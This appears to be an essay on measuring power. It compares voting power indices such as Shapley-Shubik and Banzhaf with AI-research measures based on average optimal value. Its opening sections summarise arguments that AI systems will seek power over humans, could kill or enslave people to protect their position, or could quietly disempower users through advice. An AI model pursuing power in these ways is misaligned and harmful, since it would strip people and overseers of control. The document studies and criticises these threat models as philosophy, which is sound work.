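# Voting power indices and average-optimal-value measures of power: which better tracks human disempowerment by AI?

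## What does it mean to have power, and why does the answer matter for AI?

Power, in its broadest sense, is the ability to affect what happens. Scholars in two fields have tried to quantify it. The older attempt comes from the study of voting. Napel (2017), in *Voting Power*, traces it to Lionel Penrose, who in 1946 suggested measuring a voter's power by the chance that their choice decides the result. Economists and political scientists have since developed many related measures, called power indices. The newer attempt comes from research on artificial intelligence. In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues measured the power of an agent (anything that chooses actions in pursuit of goals) by how well it could do, on average, across many goals it might have. Most later formal work on whether AI systems will seek power builds on their model.

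Voting power indices and average-optimal-value measures both bear on the worry that people will lose power to AI systems. The usual argument is that AI systems will seek power, because power helps with almost any goal (an idea philosophers call instrumental convergence), and that people will lose power as AI systems gain it. An agent that wants to cure cancer and one that wants to make paperclips both do better with more money, more computing power, and nobody switching them off.

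*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) presents a fuller version of the argument, due to the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. In this version, it will become possible and affordable by 2070 to build powerful goal-directed AI systems, and there will be strong incentives to do so. Systems that share their makers' aims will be much harder to build than systems that don't but still look attractive to deploy. Some of the misaligned systems will seek power over humans, and this power-seeking will grow until humanity as a whole has lost its power, which will be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith treats power-seeking and disempowerment as separate premises, and each needs its own defence.

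Thorstad mostly attacks the first. He writes that money would help him reach many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Even if power is useful to an agent, it does not follow that the agent will sacrifice everything else it values to get it. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic. He finds some truth in the claim that power is useful whatever one's goals, but doubts that this always lets us predict what a given agent will do.

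If the first step holds, a superhuman power-seeker might be catastrophic in several ways that Tarsney lists. Its final goals might be terrible for people, or it might kill or enslave people to protect its position. Neither danger depends on how one defines power. The AI's success might also consist in, or bring about, humanity's loss of power, and this danger does depend on the definition. The argument for it has a gap, which Bales (2024) examines in detail in *AI takeover and human disempowerment*. One agent can gain power without anyone else losing any. For example, a researcher who develops a cure for cancer may grow rich and so become able to do far more than before, and her patients, now healthy, can do more too.

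Turner and colleagues faced the same gap. They conjectured, but did not prove, that agents who value the distant future will tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of others. The second step depends entirely on the claim that others are worse off. Thorstad objects that being in a better position to achieve one's goals does not by itself imply this, since the goal might be to save the whales.

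Whether an AI system's gain in power implies a loss for someone else depends on the measure of power. If all parties' scores must add up to one, any gain by an AI system means that another party loses, though that party need not be human. Other measures allow everyone's score to rise together, so we need separate evidence to show that humans have lost power. Much therefore depends on which measure we choose, and on whether anyone should mind a loss that follows from arithmetic.

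### Power to and power over

Political theorists have long distinguished *power-to*, the ability to bring things about, from *power-over*, the ability to make other people act differently than they otherwise would. Thomas Hobbes had power-to in mind when he described a person's power as the present means to obtain some future good, and the political theorist Hanna Pitkin pointed out that the word "power" descends from Latin and French verbs meaning "to be able". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005) places Hobbes and Pitkin on the power-to side and Max Weber and Robert Dahl on the power-over side.

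*The Concept of Power* (Dahl, 1957) measures power-over as the chance that someone does a thing if you act, minus the chance that they do it if you don't. A policeman who sends traffic left when most of it was heading straight on has power over the drivers. A man on a street corner who commands the cars to drive on the right has none, since they would have done so anyway. Dahl gives the example of a student, Jones, who has a 1% chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. If Dahl threatens to fail him, the chance rises to 99%, so Dahl's power over Jones in this matter is 0.98.

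The case for expecting AI systems to seek power concerns power-to. Bales makes this point using Carlsmith's own definition, on which power is roughly whatever helps many kinds of agent pursue many kinds of objective. The conclusion that people lose out is easiest to reach from power-over, which by definition describes one party's position relative to another's. An argument that starts with power-to and ends with power-over changes the meaning of "power" partway through, and Bales judges the simple argument invalid for that reason. Carlsmith's premise about systems seeking "power over humans" shows how easily this change happens.

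Even power-over is not always a loss for the person under it. Bales borrows the example of a basketball coach who decides how the team trains and who plays where, with the players' consent and for their benefit. It would be odd to call those players disempowered. Bales reserves "domination" for illegitimate power over others, and counts it as one of several forms human disempowerment could take.

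Power-to can also harm others. An AI system that invents a new mining technique may leave everyone with more metal, but one that steals metal or reaches a limited stock first leaves others with less. Bales thinks the outcome depends on empirical matters such as how far-reaching the system's goals are and whether it gains more by force than by trade.

Theorists disagree about whether power-to and power-over are distinct. Some treat power-over as a special case of power-to, namely the ability to impose one's will on others. Pitkin and others think they are different concepts that no single account should try to merge. Abizadeh (2023), in *The Grammar of Social Power*, describes a rivalry between those who reduce all social power to power over others and those who take the power to effect outcomes as basic. Pansardi (2011), in *'Power to' and 'Power over'*, argues that the common contrast between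 the two is mistaken. Writers usually treat power-over as a relation and power-to as a capacity that an individual has, but she thinks both concern relations between people.

An example of Tarsney's supports her on this point. Some friends ordering a pizza all like mushrooms and green peppers, but they are so deferential that if any one of them asked for other toppings, the rest would go along. Each friend can therefore bring about any pizza with certainty, so they all have total power over the order at the same time. But each friend's power depends on how the others would behave, and if one of them turned stubborn, the rest would lose their total power. Tarsney expects power to become at least partly rivalrous in this way whenever agents want different things and will not defer.

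### Relational, share and absolute measures

The pizza example shows that one person's power can depend on other people even when they aren't dividing a fixed stock of it. One person's gain therefore need not be another's loss, as salaries also show. Suppose Ana earns 40,000 a year and Ben earns 42,000. Their firm gives everyone a pay rise, but Ana's is large and Ben's is small, so she now earns more than he does. The rises also push up local rents from 1,000 a month to 1,250.

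| | Ana, before | Ana, after | Ben, before | Ben, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Salary | 40,000 | 48,000 | 42,000 | 44,000 |
| Share of the two salaries | 48.8% | 52.2% | 51.2% | 47.8% |
| Months of rent a year's salary covers | 40 | 38.4 | 42 | 35.2 |

Whether Ben gained or lost depends on the measure. His salary rose, but his share of the total fell, and his salary now covers fewer months of rent. Ana's salary also covers fewer months of rent than before, although she has moved ahead of him.

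A *relational* measure gives an agent a value that depends on what other agents can do or will do. Ben's share is relational, and so is the number of months' rent he can pay, because other people's pay affects the rent. His salary, taken as a plain number, is not relational. A *share* measure is a relational measure whose values sum to a fixed total, so one agent's gain is always another's loss. The shares in the table, for example, always add up to 100 per cent. An *absolute* measure is any measure that is not a share, so everyone's value can rise or fall together. Salary is absolute. Months of rent is both absolute and relational, so the two terms are not opposites.

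Measures of power divide in the same way, as the political scientist William Riker noticed. *Some Ambiguities in the Notion of Power* (Riker, 1964) compared five formal definitions, including Dahl's and the voting index that Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik published in 1954. In the Shapley-Shubik index, everyone's power adds up to one, so any power one participant loses goes to the others. Dahl's measure is also relational, but it has no fixed total and can be zero for every pair of people at once. Riker imagined three participants with equal chances to influence an outcome and no chance to influence one another. Shapley and Shubik's method gives each of them a third, while Dahl's gives zero for every pair.

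Share measures and absolute measures each miss some changes in power. If the firm halved both Ana's and Ben's pay, their shares would stay the same, so a share measure cannot detect a loss that falls on all parties in proportion. An absolute measure can miss a loss of relative power. If AI systems doubled what every person could do while the systems' own abilities grew a hundredfold, people would have gained by an absolute measure, even though their share had collapsed. Whether that counts as disempowerment depends on what the power is for. Ben's smaller share doesn't hurt him when he buys groceries, but it matters a good deal if he and Ana are bidding for the same house.

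### The vocabulary of voting

Napel opens with a council that decides by simple majority and whose three members hold 48, 37 and 15 per cent of the votes. Any set of members who vote the same way is a *coalition*, whether or not they agreed to do so. A winning coalition is one with enough votes to pass a proposal. Here any two members form a winning coalition, as do all three, but no member can win alone.

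A *simple game* is a decision rule that determines which coalitions win. Voting theorists add a few mild conditions: the empty coalition loses, the coalition of everybody wins, and an extra supporter never turns a winning coalition into a losing one. The council is also a *weighted vote*, because its rule can be described by giving each member a weight and setting a *quota*, the total weight a winning coalition must reach. The UN Security Council fits this form if one ignores abstentions. Each of the five permanent members gets a weight of 7, each of the other ten gets a weight of 1, and the quota is 39. Nine votes that include all the permanent members reach exactly 39, and without any one permanent member the other fourteen reach only 38. Some rules can't be described this way, such as the American system of passing federal laws through the House, the Senate and the President.

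Weights are a misleading guide to power. In the council of three, the member with 48 per cent has more than three times the votes of the member with 15 per cent, yet each needs exactly one ally to pass a proposal. Weights of 1, 1 and 1 with a quota of 2 describe the same rule. Voting theorists instead count how often a member is *pivotal*, or decisive, and power indices are different ways of doing this counting. A member is pivotal if changing their vote would change the outcome, given how the others vote. If the 48 and 37 per cent members vote yes and the 15 per cent member votes no, the proposal passes and only the two supporters are pivotal. If all three vote yes, no member is pivotal.

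### The vocabulary of choice over time

A simple game covers one decision and leaves out what the players want. Research on AI agents mostly deals with sequences of decisions, and its standard model is the *Markov decision process*. A *state* is a situation the agent can be in. For a driver with a free day, the states might be home, the beach, town and the cinema. An *action* is something the agent can do in a state, such as driving to the beach or to town. The process specifies the probability of each next state, given the present state and the action. If the road to town floods one day in ten, "drive to town" takes the driver from home to town with probability 0.9 and leaves the driver at home with probability 0.1. "Markov" means that these probabilities don't depend on anything that happened earlier.

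A *reward* is a number that scores each state, say 1 for every hour a driver spends at the beach and 0 for every hour elsewhere. A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to every state. This driver's best policy is to drive from home to the beach and stay there. A driver whose rewards are at the cinema has a different best policy, even though the roads are the same. Researchers usually add a discount factor, a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

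The model has only one decision-maker. It can include other drivers as traffic that affects the probabilities, but they have no goals or choices of their own. A simple game has several members but does not include their goals.

Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, uses a Markov decision process to model an AI system that can only give advice. Someone asks it for driving directions. It is usually right, so they stop checking, and a year later they follow its route turn by turn and could not work it out alone. Their goals have not changed and the AI has taken nothing from them by force, but Oberman regards this as a loss of power. He defines power before he proves anything about losing it. He measures the person's power by what they can still secure whatever the AI advises, and the AI's power by how far it can push events away from the course the person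 would have taken.

His driver is a hard case for both older traditions. Nobody voted on anything, so there is no obvious deciding vote to count. An average over the AI's possible goals measures the AI's prospects, and a rise in those doesn't show what happened to the driver's unless someone also calculates the same average for the driver. Which kind of measure registers a loss of human power?

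## How do the Shapley-Shubik and Banzhaf indices turn a decision rule into numbers?

A power index gives each member a number based only on the decision rule. The calculation leaves out what members want, who their allies are and how well they argue, so two councils with the same rule get the same numbers even if only one has a dominant chairman. Voting theorists call power measured this way *a priori* power.

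A company with three shareholders shows how the indices work. A holds 50 per cent of the votes, B holds 49 and C holds 1, and a proposal needs 51 to pass. The winning coalitions are A with B (99 votes), A with C (51) and all three together (100). B and C together hold only 50 votes, so A can block any proposal. B and C are in the same position despite the gap in their holdings, since either can pass a proposal with A's help and neither can without it. All the indices below therefore give B and C equal numbers, but they differ in how much more power they assign to A.

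### Counting orderings

Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik proposed their index in 1954, in *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System*. The index applies what is now called the Shapley value to voting. Shapley had already devised this method to divide the proceeds of a joint venture among the partners.

Shapley and Shubik imagined members declaring their support for a bill one at a time, the keenest first. The member whose declaration turns a losing coalition into a winning one is pivotal. *The Shapley-Shubik and Banzhaf power indices as probabilities* (1988) quotes their explanation that the order represents how strongly each member supports the bill and need not match any real ballot. Napel explains that the pivotal member should have special influence because they are the least enthusiastic of those whose support the bill needs, so the others must offer them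 concessions.

The decision rule doesn't specify who will support a proposal most strongly, so Shapley and Shubik treated every order of support as equally likely. A member's index is the fraction of orders in which that member is pivotal. Three shareholders can be ordered in six ways.

| Order | Running total of votes | Pivotal member |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A, B, C | 50, 99 | B |
| A, C, B | 50, 51 | C |
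| B, A, C | 49, 99 | A |
| B, C, A | 49, 50, 100 | A |
| C, A, B | 1, 51 | A |
| C, B, A | 1, 50, 100 | A |

A is pivotal in four of the six orders, and B and C in one each, so their Shapley-Shubik values are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6 respectively.

Listing the orders soon becomes hopeless, as fifteen members can line up in more than 1.3 trillion ways. The formula groups them instead. Call a losing coalition a *swing* for member i if i is not in it and would make it win by joining. If the coalition has s members out of n in total, they can stand ahead of i in s! different orders (s! means s × (s − 1) × … × 1, and 0! is 1), and the members behind i can stand in (n − s − 1)! orders. There are n! orders altogether, so:

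Shapley-Shubik index of i = the sum, over all of i's swings, of s! × (n − s − 1)! ÷ n!

A has a swing when it joins B alone, C alone, or B and C together. The first two swings contribute 1/6 each and the third contributes 1/3, which again adds up to 2/3.

Napel gives a second interpretation of the Shapley-Shubik index that doesn't need a queue. Suppose the members are choosing a point on a scale, such as a budget, and each prefers figures closer to their own ideal. Under simple majority rule, the only proposal that can survive every challenge is the ideal of the member in the (weighted) middle. If all orders of the members' ideals are equally likely, a member's Shapley-Shubik index is the chance that their ideal is in the middle and so becomes the decision.

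### Counting coalitions

Lionel Penrose, a British geneticist and psychiatrist, had taken a different approach in 1946. According to Felsenthal and Machover's *Voting Power Measurement* (2004), he was the first to treat voting power scientifically, and the founding of the United Nations prompted his interest. He reasoned that a powerful voter is on the winning side more often than a weak one, and he calculated how often by assuming that everybody votes as if tossing a fair coin.

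Even a powerless voter is on the winning side half the time, so being on the winning side isn't power. Felsenthal and Machover (2003) give an example in *A Priori Voting Power*. In the Council of Ministers of the European Economic Community in 1958, France, Germany and Italy had 4 votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands had 2 each, and Luxembourg had 1. A proposal needed 12 votes to pass. Luxembourg's vote could matter only if the other countries cast exactly 11 votes in favour, which was impossible because they all had even numbers of votes. Yet Luxembourg was on the winning side in 32 of the 64 possible ways the six could vote.

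Penrose therefore measured power by how much a voter's chance of success exceeds one half. This turns out to depend only on how often the voter is pivotal. Let m be the probability that the voter is pivotal when the others toss coins. Whenever the voter is pivotal, the result is bound to match their vote. The rest of the time the others have already settled the result, and the voter's coin agrees with it half the time. So:

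chance of success = m + (1 − m)/2 = 1/2 + m/2

The excess over one half is m/2. In 1952 Penrose doubled his measure, which made it equal to m. This is the quantity now usually called the Banzhaf measure. The other n − 1 members can vote in 2ⁿ⁻¹ equally likely ways, so:

Banzhaf measure of i = number of i's swings ÷ 2ⁿ⁻¹

In the company example, B and C can vote in four ways. A is pivotal in all of them except the one where both vote no, which gives A a measure of 3/4. B is pivotal only when A votes yes and C votes no, and C only when A votes yes and B votes no, so they get 1/4 each. These values add up to 5/4. Dividing each by 5/4 gives the Banzhaf index, which is 3/5 for A and 1/5 each for B and C. Some writers use the name differently. In *A Survey of Algorithms for Calculating Power Indices of Weighted Majority Games*, Matsui and Matsui call the probability before this division the Banzhaf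 index.

Felsenthal and Machover also interpret the measure in terms of money. Suppose you will gain £1 million if the company passes a proposal and lose £1 million if it doesn't, and you know nothing about the shareholders' opinions. C offers to sell you the right to cast C's vote on this proposal. If you don't buy it, the proposal passes with probability 3/8, so you expect to lose £250,000. If you buy it and vote in favour, the proposal passes whenever A votes yes, so you expect to break even. The vote is therefore worth up to £250,000 to you, which is C's Banzhaf measure times £1 million.

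Penrose wanted to know how much power each country should have in a world assembly. In a country of n voters, one voter decides the national vote only if the others split evenly, and for large n the chance of this is about √(2/(πn)). That is about 0.0008 for a million voters and 0.0004 for four million. A voter in the larger country has half the chance of deciding the national vote, so the country's delegate needs twice the power in the assembly to make up for it. In general, Penrose concluded, a delegate's power should be proportional to the square root of the country's population.

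Few people noticed, and in 1965 John Banzhaf, an American lawyer, arrived at the same count independently. The Supreme Court had begun to insist that each person's vote count equally, and one way to comply without redrawing districts was to give representatives of larger districts more votes. Banzhaf thought this didn't work. His example, as Macmillan's *Suggested Readings* notes, was the Board of Supervisors of Nassau County, New York.

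The board had six seats. Hempstead's two supervisors had 9 votes each, North Hempstead had 7, Oyster Bay had 3, and Glen Cove and Long Beach had 1 each. There were 30 votes in all, and Banzhaf took the quota to be 16. Any two of the three largest members reach it (9 + 9, or 9 + 7), but one of them with all three small members reaches at most 14. The small members can therefore never change a result, so their power is zero, though they represented about 16 per cent of the county's population. Each of the three large members is pivotal in 16 of the 32 ways the others can vote, so each has a Banzhaf measure of 1/2, even though North Hempstead has fewer votes than either of Hempstead's supervisors.

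Banzhaf may have had the quota wrong. By another account, a cap had reduced Hempstead's votes from 24 to 18, but the number needed to pass a measure stayed at 19, a majority of the original 36. With the same weights and a quota of 19, Hempstead's two supervisors can no longer pass a measure by themselves, but they can with any other member. The Banzhaf measures become 15/32 for each Hempstead supervisor, 9/32 each for North Hempstead and Oyster Bay, and 1/32 for each of the two smallest members. No member is powerless, and Oyster Bay has as much power by this measure with 3 votes as North Hempstead has with 7.

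New York courts accepted the index, and Matsui and Matsui report that many counties hired mathematicians or computer scientists to calculate it. The US Supreme Court later rejected weighted voting and required districts of equal size. According to Felsenthal and Machover, American interest in measuring voting power then declined.

Banzhaf counted how many voting combinations each member could swing, and was mostly interested in the ratios between these counts. In his first paper, he denied making any assumption about which combinations were likely. Felsenthal and Machover point out that without such an assumption, he couldn't justify counting them all equally. His followers rescaled the counts to add up to one.

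### One probability for everyone, or a coin each

The Shapley-Shubik index counts orderings of voters, and the Banzhaf index counts coalitions. In 1977 the mathematician Philip Straffin showed that both give a voter's chance of being pivotal, under different assumptions about how people vote.

Suppose every member votes yes on a given proposal with the same probability p, independently of the others once p is fixed. If p is always 1/2, as in coin-tossing, a member's chance of being pivotal is the Banzhaf measure. If p instead varies between proposals, because some are more popular than others, and is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, that chance is the Shapley-Shubik index.

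In the company, A is pivotal unless B and C both vote no, which has probability (1 − p)². For a given p, then, A is pivotal with probability 1 − (1 − p)² = 2p − p². Averaging over all values of p means integrating from 0 to 1:

∫₀¹ (2p − p²) dp = 1 − 1/3 = 2/3

B is pivotal if A votes yes and C votes no:

∫₀¹ p(1 − p) dp = 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6

Putting p = 1/2 into the same two expressions, without integrating, gives 3/4 and 1/4, the Banzhaf measures.

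The general case works in the same way. The chance that a particular set of s other members votes yes, and the remaining n − s − 1 vote no, is pˢ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˢ⁻¹, and

∫₀¹ pˢ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˢ⁻¹ dp = s! (n − s − 1)! ÷ n!

which is exactly the weight that the Shapley-Shubik formula puts on a swing. There is a way to see this without calculus. Give every member a random number between 0 and 1 and line them up from lowest to highest, so that every order is equally likely. Pick one member and call their number p. Each of the others has a number below p with probability p, independently. The group standing ahead of the chosen member therefore varies at random in just the way that the group of yes-voters does in Straffin's model.

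The Banzhaf measure can be right even if members don't vote by tossing coins. If each member independently draws their own probability p of voting yes at random, each still votes yes half the time overall and no vote carries information about another, so the result is the same. Leech's *Power Indices and Probabilistic Voting Assumptions* finds that the Shapley-Shubik index needs stronger conditions than the Banzhaf measure.

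Because they share a common p, two members vote the same way two-thirds of the time under the Shapley-Shubik assumption, compared with half the time under coin-tossing. Felsenthal and Machover object that this makes voters behave like identical clones, which can't be inferred from the rule. They accept that Straffin's version of the index measures influence, but deny that it is truly *a priori*. The coin-tossing assumption also has critics, mostly people who study real elections.

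### The Security Council and the large shareholder

In a company of three, the difference between 2/3 and 3/5 is hardly worth arguing about. The difference is much greater in the UN Security Council, with its nine-vote threshold and five vetoes. (In practice a permanent member can also abstain, which neither supports a resolution nor blocks it, so Felsenthal and Machover argue that no simple game can represent the real rule.)

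An elected member is pivotal only when it is ninth in the queue, behind all five permanent members and three of the other nine elected members. There are 84 ways to choose those three, so an elected member's Shapley-Shubik index is 84 × 8! × 6! ÷ 15!, or about 0.19 per cent. The ten elected members together have 1.9 per cent, and each permanent member has 19.6 per cent.

For the Banzhaf index, an elected member's swings are the same 84 combinations. A permanent member has 848 swings, one for each way that the other four permanent members and at least four of the ten elected members can vote yes. The fifteen members have 5,080 swings in total. The elected members have 840 of these, a combined share of 16.5 per cent, which is almost nine times their Shapley-Shubik share. Each permanent member has 16.7 per cent. Abe (2026), in *Measuring Concentration of Power in Approval Voting Games*, puts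 the ratio between a permanent and an elected member at about 100 to 1 on the Shapley-Shubik index and 10 to 1 on the Banzhaf index.

Straffin's model explains the gap. If members toss coins, the other four permanent members all vote yes only one time in sixteen. Usually at least one of them has vetoed the proposal, so another veto changes nothing, and a permanent member is pivotal only about 5 per cent of the time. With a common p, some proposals are very popular. At p = 0.9 a permanent member is pivotal about 66 per cent of the time, because the resolution is otherwise almost sure to pass. An elected member is pivotal only about four times in 100,000, because the other members' votes almost never leave the resolution exactly one vote short. The popular proposals dominate the Shapley-Shubik average, and a permanent member's veto is often decisive on them.

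The indices can even disagree about whether a reform made a member stronger or weaker. Until 1965 the Council had six elected members and needed seven votes to pass a resolution. Gonit Sora's *Is it me, or is "Veto" starting to sound really good* gives the elected members a combined 1.3 per cent under that rule on the Shapley-Shubik index. The reform added four elected seats, which raised the combined share but lowered each seat's from 0.22 to 0.19 per cent. On the Banzhaf index, an elected seat's value rose slightly, from 1.59 to 1.65 per cent. The Banzhaf measure, which isn't a share of total power, also rose, from 0.49 to 0.51 per cent.

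The Shapley-Shubik index can give a large voter a lower score than the Banzhaf measure does. Take a company with 1,000 shares and a quota of 501, where one person owns 400 shares and 600 people own one each. The large shareholder is pivotal whenever between 101 and 500 of the small ones vote yes. If the small shareholders toss coins, about 300 will vote yes, give or take a few dozen, so the large shareholder's Banzhaf measure is almost 1. If they instead all vote yes with the same probability p, drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, every number of yes votes from 0 to 600 is equally likely. The large shareholder is pivotal for 400 of these 601 numbers, so the Shapley-Shubik index is 0.67. In the other 201 cases, so many small shareholders vote the same way that the large one can't change the outcome. Felsenthal and Machover cite a study by Leech of large corporations with this kind of ownership, in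 which Banzhaf values came much closer than Shapley-Shubik values to experts' judgements of the large shareholders' real power.

Still, Napel points out that the two indices never rank members in opposite orders in a weighted vote, and a member with more votes never scores lower than one with fewer. He recommends Penrose and Banzhaf's approach when outsiders put take-it-or-leave-it proposals to a body, and Shapley and Shubik's when the members shape the proposals and differ along some scale, such as left to right.

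### What the axioms settle

Shapley derived his value by writing down conditions, or axioms, that any reasonable division of a joint gain should meet, and proving that only one division meets them all. The shares must add up to the whole gain, players in identical positions must get identical shares, a player who never contributes anything must get nothing, and a player's share in two games added together must equal the sum of their shares in each.

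Shapley and Shubik took this to show that any other way of assigning power in a committee would lead to contradictions. Felsenthal and Machover point out that this is false. Shapley's proof covers all cooperative games, in which a coalition can be worth any amount. In a simple game, a coalition is worth 1 if it wins and 0 if it loses. If two simple games are added, a coalition that wins in both is worth 2, so the sum isn't a simple game and the last axiom doesn't apply.

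In 1975 the mathematician Pradeep Dubey repaired the argument with a replacement called the transfer axiom. Any two decision rules for the same members can be combined into a strict rule, under which a coalition must win by both, and a lenient rule, under which winning by either is enough. The axiom requires that a member's power under the two original rules have the same sum as their power under the strict and lenient rules.

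The company shows why this is enough to fix the index. Its rule is the lenient combination of "A and B must both agree" and "A and C must both agree". The strict combination of these is "all three must agree". Rules of this kind, on which a certain group must be unanimous and nobody else matters, are easy to score. Outsiders get zero, insiders get equal amounts, and if the total must be 1, each of t insiders gets 1/t. Hence:

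A's power = 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/3 = 2/3

B's power = 1/2 + 0 − 1/3 = 1/6

C's is the same as B's. Any simple game breaks down into unanimity rules like this, so the axioms allow only one index, the Shapley-Shubik index.

Dubey and Shapley did the same for the Banzhaf measure in 1979, in *Mathematical Properties of the Banzhaf Power Index*. They kept three of the axioms and changed only the required total, from 1 to the total number of swings divided by 2ⁿ⁻¹. When t members must be unanimous, each is pivotal only if the other t − 1 all vote yes, so each gets 1/2ᵗ⁻¹. For the company, A's power is 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/4 = 3/4, and B's is 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4.

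So the two indices differ formally only in what their values should add up to. It isn't obvious that the axioms help anyone decide this. Napel admits that Dubey and Shapley's total is artificial, and it does come close to assuming the answer. A total of 1 looks more natural, but it assumes that power itself is a fixed prize for the members to share. Felsenthal and Machover don't find the transfer axiom compelling either. Annick Laruelle and Federico Valenciano replaced it with more transparent conditions in *Shapley–Shubik and Banzhaf indices revisited* (2001), and again a single axiom separated the two indices.

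### Deegan-Packel, Johnston and Holler

Three less common indices change which coalitions count, or how much credit each member gets for being in one. Two of them use only *minimal* winning coalitions, those that would lose if any member left. In the company, these are A with B and A with C. The coalition of all three isn't minimal because it would still win if B or C left.

John Deegan and Edward Packel published their index in 1978. It treats every minimal winning coalition as equally likely and divides one unit of power equally among its members. A gets half a unit from each of the two coalitions, which averages to 1/2, while B and C get 1/4 each. The reasoning is that winners won't want to share the spoils with anyone they don't need. Strangely, the index can give a member with fewer votes a higher score. Matsui and Matsui describe a vote with weights 20, 6, 5, 2, 1, 1, 1 and 1 and a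 quota of 26, in which the member with 6 votes scores 1/14 and the member with 5 votes scores 5/21, more than three times as much. The member with 6 votes can win with just the largest member, so they appear in only one minimal winning coalition. The member with 5 votes needs the largest member and any one of the five smallest, so they appear in five.

The geographer R. J. Johnston proposed his index in the same year, after the political scientist Michael Laver criticised him for using the Banzhaf index. Laver thought that members who could each bring down a coalition should share the credit. Johnston partly agreed. For every winning coalition, minimal or not, his index splits one unit equally among the members whose departure would make it lose. In the company, A shares one unit with B, shares another with C, and takes a whole unit from the coalition of all three, in which only A is indispensable.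 A therefore gets 2 units and B and C get half a unit each, or 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6 after rescaling. Felsenthal and Machover regard the index as a compromise between two incompatible ideas of power, with no justification of its own.

Manfred Holler's public good index, from 1982, counts the minimal winning coalitions each member belongs to and rescales the counts so that they add up to one. A belongs to two, and B and C to one each, which gives 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Holler argued that every member should get full credit for a coalition because the result of a vote is often something all the winners enjoy at once, like a new road, so there is nothing to divide. Like the Deegan-Packel index, the public good index can rank a heavier member below a lighter one. At the American Constitutional Convention of 1787, the Maryland delegate Luther Martin worried that the large states would have too much power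 in the House of Representatives, and Felsenthal and Machover think the method implicit in his argument was closest to Holler's.

The table gives all five indices for the company, together with the combined share of the ten elected members of the Security Council.

| Index | A (50) | B (49) | C (1) | Ten elected Council members |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shapley-Shubik | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1.9% |
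| Johnston | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 11.0% |
| Banzhaf | 3/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 16.5% |
| Deegan-Packel | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 44.4% |
| Holler | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 44.4% |

The last two give the same result for the Council because all its minimal winning coalitions have nine members, so dividing the unit makes no difference. Abe remarks that such a wide range lets critics of a voting rule choose an index that makes power look concentrated, while its defenders choose another.

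### Large bodies

A computer can quickly check every coalition in a fifteen-member council, but this is much harder for the American Electoral College. If each state and the District of Columbia votes as a bloc, the College has 51 members, and when we measure one member's power, the other 50 can vote in about a quadrillion ways.

The standard shortcut works because only a coalition's total weight matters. In the company, the possible totals without A are 0, 1, 49 and 50 votes, with one coalition for each. A is pivotal when the total is from 1 to 50, so A has three swings. For a larger body, a program adds one member at a time to build a table of how many coalitions reach each total. The Electoral College has 538 votes, so the table needs only 539 rows. For the Shapley-Shubik index, the program also splits these counts by the number of members in the coalition.

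Matsui and Matsui report the results of this method for the electoral votes of the 1990s, which took a few minutes to compute on an ordinary workstation of the time. The largest state had 54 votes and the smallest had 3. Their Shapley-Shubik indices were 10.8 per cent and 0.54 per cent, and their Banzhaf measures were 0.47 and 0.023, so on both the largest state was about twenty times as powerful as the smallest, with eighteen times the votes. Their Deegan-Packel indices were 2.1 per cent and 1.9 per cent.

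The shortcut fails if the weights are very large numbers that rarely produce the same total, because the table then becomes as long as the list of coalitions. Matsui and Matsui show that even finding out whether the smallest member has any power is NP-complete, which means nobody knows a method that stays fast as the problem grows. The usual remedy is to draw random orders of the members, or random coalitions, and count how often each member is pivotal. Ten thousand random orders are enough to estimate A's 2/3 to within about one percentage point. The estimate would be much less accurate, relative to its size, for an elected member of the Security Council, who would be pivotal in only about nineteen of those orders.

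## Are power indices relative by construction?

Only some power indices are relative by construction. The Shapley-Shubik index measures shares of power, because its values add up to one under every decision rule. The Banzhaf measure has no fixed total, so everyone's value can rise or fall together. It becomes a share only when rescaled into the Banzhaf index.

Writers on voting power have often missed this, partly because the measure and the index have nearly the same name. In 1980 the political theorist Brian Barry attacked both the Shapley-Shubik and Banzhaf indices for assuming that the power in a committee always sums to one. He proposed his own measure, which Felsenthal and Machover recognised as half the Banzhaf measure. They admit that they, too, once treated the Banzhaf index as a share of a fixed quantity.

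### Influence and prizes

Felsenthal and Machover blame the confusion on two different ideas of voting power, which they and William Zwicker named in 1998. *I-power* is a voter's influence over whether a proposal passes. *P-power* is a voter's expected share of a fixed prize that goes to the winners.

Suppose a town council votes on whether to build a bridge. Councillors who vote against it can still drive across it, so each votes for what they want. They needn't strike any deals, and the ballot can be secret. A councillor's I-power is their chance of deciding whether the bridge is built. Now suppose parties in a parliament are trying to form a government, and the coalition that wins a majority will divide twenty ministries among its members. A party outside the coalition gets nothing, so every party bargains to join it. A secret ballot would make the bargains unenforceable. A party's P-power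 is the fraction of the ministries it can expect.

Felsenthal and Machover (2000), in *Myths and Meanings of Voting Power*, argue that influence, or I-power, is absolute and becomes relative only after rescaling. If your influence is 1/2, you settle the matter half the time, however much influence anyone else has. They think P-power, a voter's expected share of the prize, has no absolute version, because the size of the prize depends on what is at stake and the voting rule affects only how the winners divide it. On this view, the Banzhaf measure captures I-power and the Shapley-Shubik index is meant to capture P-power. The sociologist James Coleman anticipated the distinction in 1971. He thought that winners rarely divide spoils, except in cases like a party convention, where delegates who backed the nominee can expect rewards. Usually, he thought, the question is whether a body will act,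 and the action has consequences that the winners can't divide among themselves.

### Why the total changes

Three voters under majority rule can vote in eight ways. In two of these they all agree and none is pivotal. In the other six they split two to one, and both members of the majority are pivotal. The average number of pivotal voters is therefore 12/8, or 1.5, which equals the sum of the three voters' Banzhaf measures of 1/2 each. Turnovec, Mercik and Mazurkiewicz, in *I-Power and P-Power*, interpret this sum as the average number of members who could change the result.

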